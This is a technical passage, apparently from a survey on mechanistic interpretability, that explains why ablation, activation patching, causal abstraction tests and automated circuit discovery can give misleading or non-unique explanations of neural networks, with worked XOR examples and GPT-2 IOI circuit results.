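An ablation can also have no effect even though the component was contributing. Mueller traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind most interventions, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. The theory has trouble with what philosophers call overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy hit a bottle with rocks at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only one of the rocks is removed, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither rock caused the damage.

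The corresponding case in a network is two neurons that can each drive a third nearly to its maximum. When both are active, removing one at a time reveals almost nothing about either. This is the OR circuit with continuous values. Removing both would reveal them, but a researcher who doesn't know which pair to try faces a large search. GPT-2 small's attention heads form 10,296 pairs, and the heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Mueller suggests testing with more varied inputs and injecting activations as well as removing them, since injection finds components that are sufficient on their own.

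It is less certain how often this matters in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them still has a noticeable effect. Preemption is better documented. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A researcher can find the first cause by ablation, but can find the backup only by removing the first cause and searching again.

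Dependence can also fail to be transitive: B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been safe anyway. Similarly, neuron A may strongly affect neuron B, and B the output, while A has little effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels B's influence. The output would depend on A if all of A's influence had to pass through B and A could set B to any of its values. That is unlikely for a single head or neuron in a transformer, because information can bypass it through the residual stream in many ways.

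So one component can be necessary for a second, and the second for the output, without the first being necessary for the output. For example, an earlier study examined how the 70-million-parameter Pythia model continues a numbered list. It selected features by their effect on the final output and found a feature for numerical succession that seemed to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. These features help produce the succession feature, but the earlier search missed them because it measured only effects on the output.

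### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of preemption in a language model comes from the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes only. When they patched just the direct routes to the logits, they found three late heads that strongly favoured the right name, which they called name movers. These heads attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. When the team passed names through the heads' value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

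Patching the name movers' queries then led to four "S-inhibition" heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S stands for the subject, John). These depend on the duplicate-token and induction heads, which pass on mainly the position where the repeated name first appeared. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which makes the model less confident in the right answer.

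Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so they were not necessary for the output. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had mostly copied the repeated name, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

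The backups also limit what can be concluded from the circuit's faithfulness score. The circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference when run without the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the sets of heads that would produce the largest gap, it rose to as much as 3.09, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56. The circuit evidently leaves out parts of the model that matter once certain heads are removed.

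Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and should favour networks that can tolerate losing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers while language models recalled facts. Other layers compensated even in models trained without dropout, which is evidence that dropout is not the full explanation. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the probability of the most likely next token. Ablating one layer tended to affect only a small number of later layers.

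Heimersheim and Nanda cite this work as finding that the backup restores about 70% of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. The ablation would still detect the component, but a researcher who took the drop as its contribution would underestimate it by a factor of more than three. Rushing and Nanda followed up these findings in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

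*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that layers also counteract each other in intact models. The paper measures the direction of what each layer adds to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was still absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

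Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer and found that the next one adjusts the strength of its correction to match. Ablation can therefore mislead in another way. If removing a layer also removes the correction that the next layer would have made, the residual stream changes by less than the layer's own contribution. This effect doesn't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, however, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families in which it is absent.

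### States the model never enters

Like the other experiments in this section, the compensation experiments may reveal little about how a model normally works, because a model whose name movers are switched off on an ordinary sentence is in a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are common. Even copying from natural activations can produce them. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and one input gives (r, 0) while another gives (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The team also measured three popular methods on real models, and the patched activations differed from the natural ones in every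 case.

Some of these departures are harmless, such as a shift along a direction that the later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call others pernicious because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a network with three hidden units that outputs class A if the units' sum is above zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two possible inputs. The patch adds the average difference between the classes to a class-B input to test whether this direction carries the distinction.

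| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the output from B to A, as the researcher hoped. For the first B input, the change comes entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. For the second, it comes through unit 1, which the network does use for class A. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Grant and colleagues also extend the network so that the first patch produces class A in one context and an unrelated third class in another.

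Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that search for the activations to patch. The best known such method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the directions in activation space that best play the role of a chosen variable in interchange interventions. The remedy adds a penalty to the search, based on how far each patched activation is from the average of natural activations that already have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a light penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. They warn that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

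Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to build such a test. They planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway had a threshold just above any activity the test prompts produced, so the models' behaviour did not change, but an intervention could push activity over the threshold. By switching the pathway off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on it.

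The obvious check for false successes, measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones, did not work. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

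A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later MLP neuron back into the range it occupies in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped for some models and tasks but failed for others.

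Methods that search for the best intervention, such as DAS, were especially vulnerable to the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mostly through the pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural downstream activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples. Liu and Chen did not test the penalty on the larger models.

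Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. This suggests only that pathways of that kind are rare, since the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases where every neuron stayed within range. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the check flagged about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement.

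Most of this work concerns interventions that try to produce a particular answer, but unnatural values can also distort tests of necessity. An unnatural value can make a component look necessary by disrupting later layers that don't use the component's information, as zeroing seems to have done in Yavuz's capitals experiment. It can also make a component look dispensable by activating a pathway that normally does nothing and that rescues the output. Replacement values from closely matched prompts reduce the first risk, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over zero or mean ablation. They reduce the second risk less, since the backup name movers took over even though Wang and colleagues had used carefully matched averages.

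### From "breaks without it" to "the task requires it"

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) measures how patching changes the probability a model gives each reading of an idiom, and treats a drop as "implying the component is necessary". This usage is common, and it is reasonable as shorthand for a result about one model, one set of prompts and one kind of replacement. It is a mistake to conclude from such a result that the task itself requires the component.

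That inference moves from a premise about one set of weights to a conclusion about every network that can do the task, or at least every successful network in some reference class. Training adjusted the rest of the network while the component was in place, so later layers came to rely on its output and, unsurprisingly, fail without it. The failure measures how much this network depends on the component. A network that had never developed the component would have different weights elsewhere too, and those weights might do the job in another way. The two hand-built XOR networks are the simplest example. Finding out whether a particular network could learn to manage without a component requires a different experiment, in which one removes the component and continues training.

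The IOI task is a less artificial case. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention, and corrupting that signal sharply lowers the logit difference. But Adhikari's toy network, which has two heads in one layer, shows that a network can choose the right name without one head steering another, at least in a much simpler version of the task.

GPT-2 small's output survived the loss of its three name movers because backup heads took over the same role, so the result also doesn't show that the task can be done without moving names. Every transformer that solves IOI may need some component to carry the name to the end of the sentence, even though GPT-2 small doesn't need any particular head to do it. Ablation can't establish this need across all transformers either, since the experiment didn't test other networks.

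## Several algorithms can fit one small network

Ablation can show that a neuron matters without showing what it computes. To explain the computation, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. In a very small network they can test every candidate of a given kind, and usually many pass. These candidates all describe the same set of weights, so their passing doesn't show that the network could have worked in any of these ways.

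### Testing an algorithm against a network

The usual test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher starts with an algorithm that has named variables and a map that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention that the map can translate:

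map(network run with an intervention) = algorithm run with the translated intervention

So changing the network and then translating its state has to give the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

The counting network for XOR, relu(x + y) − 2 relu(x + y − 1), makes a convenient example. Suppose someone proposes that it computes "x OR y" and "x AND y", and outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. The map takes OR from the first hidden unit, where 0 means that OR is 0, and 1 or 2 means that OR is 1. It takes AND from the second hidden unit, which is always 0 or 1. An output above 0.5 counts as 1. An interchange intervention on AND needs two inputs, a base and a source:

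1. Run the base input (0, 1). The hidden units are 1 and 0, and the output is 1.
2. Run the source input (1, 1) and record the second unit, which is 1.
3. Run the base again with the second unit held at 1. The output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which counts as 0.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The base gives OR = 1, the source gives AND = 1, and the output is 0.

The network and the algorithm agree on this swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree. For one variable and n possible inputs,

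IIA = (number of base–source pairs with matching outputs) / n²

With four inputs, the counting network has 16 pairs for each variable. The proposed algorithm matches the network on every pair, so its IIA is 1 for both OR and AND.

These swaps can rule out algorithms that match the network on every ordinary input. The rule "output 1 if OR and AND differ" gives the right answer on all four inputs, because OR = 0 and AND = 1 never occur together. But with (0, 0) as the base, taking the second unit from (1, 1) produces that combination. The network's output is then 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0, while the rule gives 1. The rule's IIA is 15/16 for each variable.

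More than one description can get a perfect score. The original description of the units in terms of counting also passes every swap. It is compatible with the OR-and-AND account, which only differs by treating the counts 1 and 2 as the same value. Geiger and colleagues' theory allows values to be merged in this way.

Larger networks have too many pairs to test, so researchers sample them. Their conclusion then depends on the assumption that the match also holds under the interventions they did not test. In *Position*, Lin and Liu say that papers should disclose, among other assumptions, that this match is preserved under intervention. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. The stricter notion of constructive abstraction therefore requires each variable to have its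 own, non-overlapping group of activations.

### An exhaustive search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained small networks so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations, which they did under both of the strategies researchers commonly use.

The circuit-first strategy, called "where-then-what", looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its components. The algorithm-first strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could represent its variables. Two explanations of the same behaviour, found by the same strategy, count as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

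The main example is a network trained on XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. For the circuit-first search, the team ran every possible sub-network with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that made no errors. They then searched each remaining circuit layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activations. For the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and tried every way of assigning the algorithms' intermediate values to groups of neurons. They kept the mappings with an IIA of 1, discarded any that a more inclusive mapping already covered, and called the rest minimal.

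| Search | Criterion | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors when run alone | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Gates consistent with the activations | 45,543 (535.8 per circuit on average) |
| Minimal mappings of two algorithms | IIA of 1 | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect mappings. The search for interpretations also missed some possibilities, because it assigned each gate to a single neuron.

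Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network of the same size in more detail, and it helps explain the large numbers. It has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations between them. One of these circuits has 24 interpretations. In twelve of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer signals that the inputs are not both on, and in the other twelve it signals that neither is on. Both are possible because the neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. Treating the neuron as a logic gate requires dividing these three levels into 0 and 1, and the line can go in either place. Choices like this at different neurons can combine, so the number of interpretations multiplies.

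The two readings give the neuron different roles, so they conflict if each neuron must be a logic gate. But the conflict comes partly from that requirement. One could instead describe the neuron as tracking how many inputs are on, which would account for all three levels.

The algorithm-first search left much less to choose from in this second network. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four passed, with twelve placements in total. The first two of the four were

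NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

The four formulas use the same neurons. The second swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 for both intermediate values, and the other two add a step that doesn't affect the answer. All four are therefore versions of "OR and not AND". Much of the remaining variety arises because two neurons in the first layer can each carry the OR. This network gives strong evidence that the algorithm's location is not unique, but weaker evidence that the algorithm itself is not unique.

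Networks of this size averaged about 107,000 circuit interpretations, but only 2.7 fitting algorithms and about ten mappings. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two searches covered different sets of candidates. Still, the algorithm-first criterion tests what happens when activations change, and a reading that only fits the recorded activations can fail that test, as the rule "OR and AND differ" did.

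### Width, tasks and scale

Wider networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found no explanation. The interpretation counts are too low because the team tested only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network's components. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

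Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. Under both strategies, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four gates, after which the changes were no longer statistically significant. They had expected a decrease because a network with several tasks might use its activations more efficiently and use a smaller part of itself for each task. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which share their neurons among many tasks, are less ambiguous than the width results suggest.

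Several interpretations still fit after better training. Training longer, until the error was very small, modestly reduced the number of fitting algorithms but not the number of mappings for each algorithm. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate with their random initial weights allowed several explanations.

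The team also trained a larger network on images of zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. The early layers were too large to search, so the team searched only the last four and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. If the early layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because each of the later circuits can complete it. So putting a large network in front doesn't remove the ambiguity. However, the part the team searched was still tiny, and they counted circuits rather than algorithms.

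### Stricter tests for circuits

Preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that a single extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

It may help to count explanations more carefully. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* groups both circuits and alignments by shared interpretation, so two neurons that can both carry the OR need not produce two rival interpretations. The paper also points out that every network has a trivial description, with effectively one internal variable and the others held constant, so an explanation can fit the network without being informative.

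Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every component. Anyone who leaves a neuron out of a circuit would have to show that the omission is causally justified. Ordinary IIA doesn't include this check, because it tests only the neurons that the map assigns to a variable.

Counterfactual tests can put this requirement into practice by treating the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. A researcher then applies noising and denoising to each of the two:

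| Test | Transplant | A good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into the corrupted run | Restores the clean output |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into the clean run | Breaks the clean output |
| Completeness | Clean environment into the corrupted run | Does not let the environment restore the output |
| Independence | Corrupted environment into the clean run | Keeps the clean output |

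Sufficiency and necessity tests check the circuit itself, while completeness and independence tests check whether anything important remains outside it. In an informal trial on a toy network, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency, and several for necessity. Completeness and independence narrowed the candidates, since one set of neurons had the highest score for both. But the tests could not distinguish between versions of that circuit with the same neurons and different connections between them, because all the versions received the same scores.

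Tests that overwrite activations cannot distinguish between two proposed circuits that contain the same neurons but connect them differently, because transplanting either one overwrites the same values. To find out which connections matter, a researcher has to intervene on what passes along each connection, as path patching does, or examine the weights.

### When the map does the work

The XOR searches used maps that assign variables to whole neurons. That is too strict for features that are directions across many neurons, so researchers let the map convert a layer's activations to new coordinates before a swap and back again afterward. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a rotation. However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the change of coordinates to be a rotation, or even linear.

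Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets these five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
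- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own place and leave at least one neuron spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps in which the new values come from other inputs, as in ordinary interchange interventions. The map in the proof is in effect a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, so the table can list the value that the algorithm's variable should have for each pattern. It stores that value in one coordinate and uses the others to preserve the information about the input. After a swap, the table converts the new combination of coordinates into a pattern that makes the later layers give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The map can therefore contain the whole algorithm, even if the network does something quite different.

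The second and third assumptions are the most likely to fail. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding, and cite evidence that it nearly holds in practice. They concede that the third can fail in theory.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. The team therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, first on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the output is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm decides whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. For example, the output for the base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) is "false". Replacing its result for the second pair with the one from the source (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) should change the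 output to "true". Geiger and colleagues had built a network by hand that passes every test of this kind.

Sutter and colleagues used number vectors in place of shapes and trained a network with three layers. With linear maps, the natural algorithm fitted well in the earlier layers and much worse in the third. Researchers would usually take this pattern as evidence of where the network represents the two results. With a non-linear map, the fit was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer distinguished between them. The most complex maps also achieved over 80% IIA on a network with random weights. But an algorithm that copied the first object and did the rest in a single step stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, which the team attributes to the maps having too little capacity.

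For IOI, the algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and it uses this variable to choose the answer. The team tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to models of all sizes. The fit was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size and somewhat worse for the fully trained small models.

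A model with random weights doesn't identify indirect objects, so it can't be using the algorithm to identify them. The perfect score must come from what the map learned. Without a limit on the map, a high IIA alone is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

### Restricting the map

Linear maps gave more plausible results in the same experiment. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise at about step 3,000, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA from the start. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. But they have no principled argument for this preference, and they note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too may learn some of the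 task.

It is also unclear how often linear maps would miss something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks can store symbol sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear maps from brain activity to computational models are too permissive or too restrictive.

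Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one test, such a map could find a spurious pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. A network that contains an imitation may also have the real variable, perhaps in non-linear form, so the paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, along with tasks hard enough to expose imitations.

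Testing a map on new cases is another safeguard, but it can miss failures if those cases are too similar to the training data. In the main IOI experiments, the maps worked on new sentences containing names used in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the IIA was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to locate the variable.

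### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also cite a dispute over DAS, whose critics said that its interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still predict and control behaviour.

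This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to steer one model under conditions like those of the tests, but it is less reassuring under other conditions. The rule "output 1 if OR and AND differ" correctly predicts all four outputs of the counting network and the results of 30 of the 32 swaps, but it is wrong about the other two. The two formulations of mechanics don't have this problem, because they agree on every prediction.

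The pragmatic view also makes it harder to study whether a mechanism is contingent. A criterion suited to controlling one model may be too loose for comparing many. If researchers accept both a mechanism M and its rival N as explanations of every network, they can't count how many networks have M.

### Why other explanations are not other networks

The 45,702 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found in their first XOR network support the description claim but not the reachability claim. Some of the explanations may be true together, for example because two neurons carry the same information. When explanations conflict, at most one can be right.

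The number of explanations that fit a network is also independent of whether its mechanism is contingent. If the reference class fixes everything, including the seed, and the hardware is perfectly reliable, every run produces the same XOR network. No other mechanism can appear, although 45,702 explanations still fit. Now suppose a procedure produces the counting network in half of its runs and the difference network in the other half, and a strict criterion leaves exactly one explanation for each. The mechanism is then contingent, even though neither network is ambiguous.

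Sutter and colleagues' theorem gives even more reason to doubt that an algorithm's good fit is evidence that training could have produced it. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets the theorem's assumptions. A good fit would then be equally strong evidence for all these algorithms, including any that the training procedure could never reach.

The circuit search also provides some evidence about other networks. Each of the 85 perfect circuits computes XOR by itself, so setting the weights of all the excluded connections to zero would give a working network with the same architecture. This supports an expressibility claim by showing that other weights solve the task. How many of the 85 count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description, since many may be the same computation with a redundant part removed. Nobody obtained these networks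 by training, so they leave the reachability claim open.

Redundancy in one network could still suggest what to look for in others. If two neurons in one network can each carry the OR, training from another seed might produce a network in which only one does. Testing this requires training more networks and comparing them by a criterion strict enough that some could fail it.

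## Several circuits can be extracted from one language model

Méloux and colleagues could test every sub-network of their XOR networks because those networks were tiny. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in the graph that researchers usually search, far too many to try every combination, so search programs return one circuit at a time. Repeated searches of the same model often return quite different circuits, although seeing one at a time makes it easy to speak of "the" circuit for a task. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether these circuits are different mechanisms or different samples of one mechanism.

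### How a program finds a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. A person still chooses the task, the prompts and the level of detail of the graph. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), then does the following:

1. Run the model on corrupted prompts and record the activations.
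2. Start from the output and work back towards the input. At each edge, replace the value it carries with the corrupted one.
3. Score the edge by how much further this moves the predictions from the full model's. If the score is below a threshold, remove the edge for good.
4. After testing every edge, run the remaining circuit and evaluate it.

The score uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model, H the current graph and H′ the same graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

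KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

where τ is the threshold. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

ACDC is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a removal. Suppose that edges a and b carry the same signal and either one is enough to produce the output. If ACDC tests a first, it removes a because the output doesn't change. It then keeps b, because removing both would break the output. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing.

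Other methods, such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, learn a mask over all the edges at once. Each edge gets a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and gradient descent trains the gates while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss rewards good performance and penalizes open gates. Rounding each gate to 0 or 1 gives the circuit. These methods can weigh edges against one another, which a greedy search can't, but two runs can produce different circuits because the gates' starting values and the noise during training are random. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes less compute. It estimates each edge's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

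### Judging a circuit

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the edges outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could greatly change faithfulness scores. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to do. For IOI, edges given values from a corrupted sentence can still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name, whereas if those edges are set to zero, the circuit has to do the whole task. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

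In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for whether a circuit is a good one. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. Their independence test checks whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is still statistically related to the full model's performance. Their minimality test checks whether any edges can be removed without significantly changing the circuit's performance.

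Another proposed test compares a circuit with random ones. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied this test to an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with 0.4% of the model's nodes. The circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when these contained up to about 60% of the model.

A second, very different circuit could also pass the equivalence, minimality and random-circuit tests. The independence test comes closer to testing whether a circuit is unique, because a circuit should fail it if the rest of the model can still do the task.

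### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits on purpose. They used DiscoGP, which looks for circuits that work even when all other edges carry zeros. (They call such a circuit a "sheaf".) After finding one circuit, R, they searched again with an extra penalty in the loss:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × the sum of p(e) over all edges e in R

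Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and p(e), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new search favours edge e. The penalty grows as the search reuses more of R's edges. The rest of the loss rewards accuracy, sparsity and completeness (the model should fail without the circuit).

For IOI in GPT-2 small, they obtained these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
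| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| IOI accuracy when run alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is very small, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. The circuits differ less in their components than in their edges, since 64% of the components that appear in either circuit appear in both. On eight other test sets, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

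The penalty accounts for part of this difference. Two IOI searches that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, the circuits used 6,560 edges in total and shared 20 of them. Chen and colleagues take the drop in shared edges as evidence against a common core. But 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 shared edges reached over 90% accuracy when run alone. The results look more like a small core that the searches kept finding even though the penalty discouraged its reuse.

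Changing only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer also produced different IOI circuits, which had 174 of 608 edges in common (29%). When the team used zeros instead of corrupted values, the shared fraction fell to 4% (302 of 6,951 edges), so the amount of variation depends heavily on the ablation.

There also seem to be more ways to build a circuit when it has to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. Edge Pruning circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token overlapped by at least 34%. Those trained only to perform the IOI task overlapped by as little as 6%.

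### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found one with three edges, which form a chain:

input → first MLP → head 7 of layer 10 → output

The middle connection feeds only the head's values, not its queries or keys. Layer and head numbers start from zero. On its own, the chain chose the right name in 86.7% of sentences. DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80% when the team barred it from using these three edges.

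The chain therefore looks like an essential core, but Chen and colleagues argue that it isn't. They removed its edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can lose any one of the three edges, but not any two. This is odd for a chain, because cutting one link should already stop it from carrying the name, so a second cut should make little difference. The three edges must do something else in the intact model. For instance, removing the head's direct connection to the output still leaves its connections to the last layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model has a complete substitute for the chain.

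They also split the task by the order of the names, so that the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half of the sentences and always the second in the other. For each half, DiscoGP found accurate circuits without any of the three edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core seems indispensable only when one treats IOI as a single task. However, a circuit for one half can succeed by always giving the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated, so these results don't show that a circuit could do the whole task without the core.

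### A counting argument for many circuits

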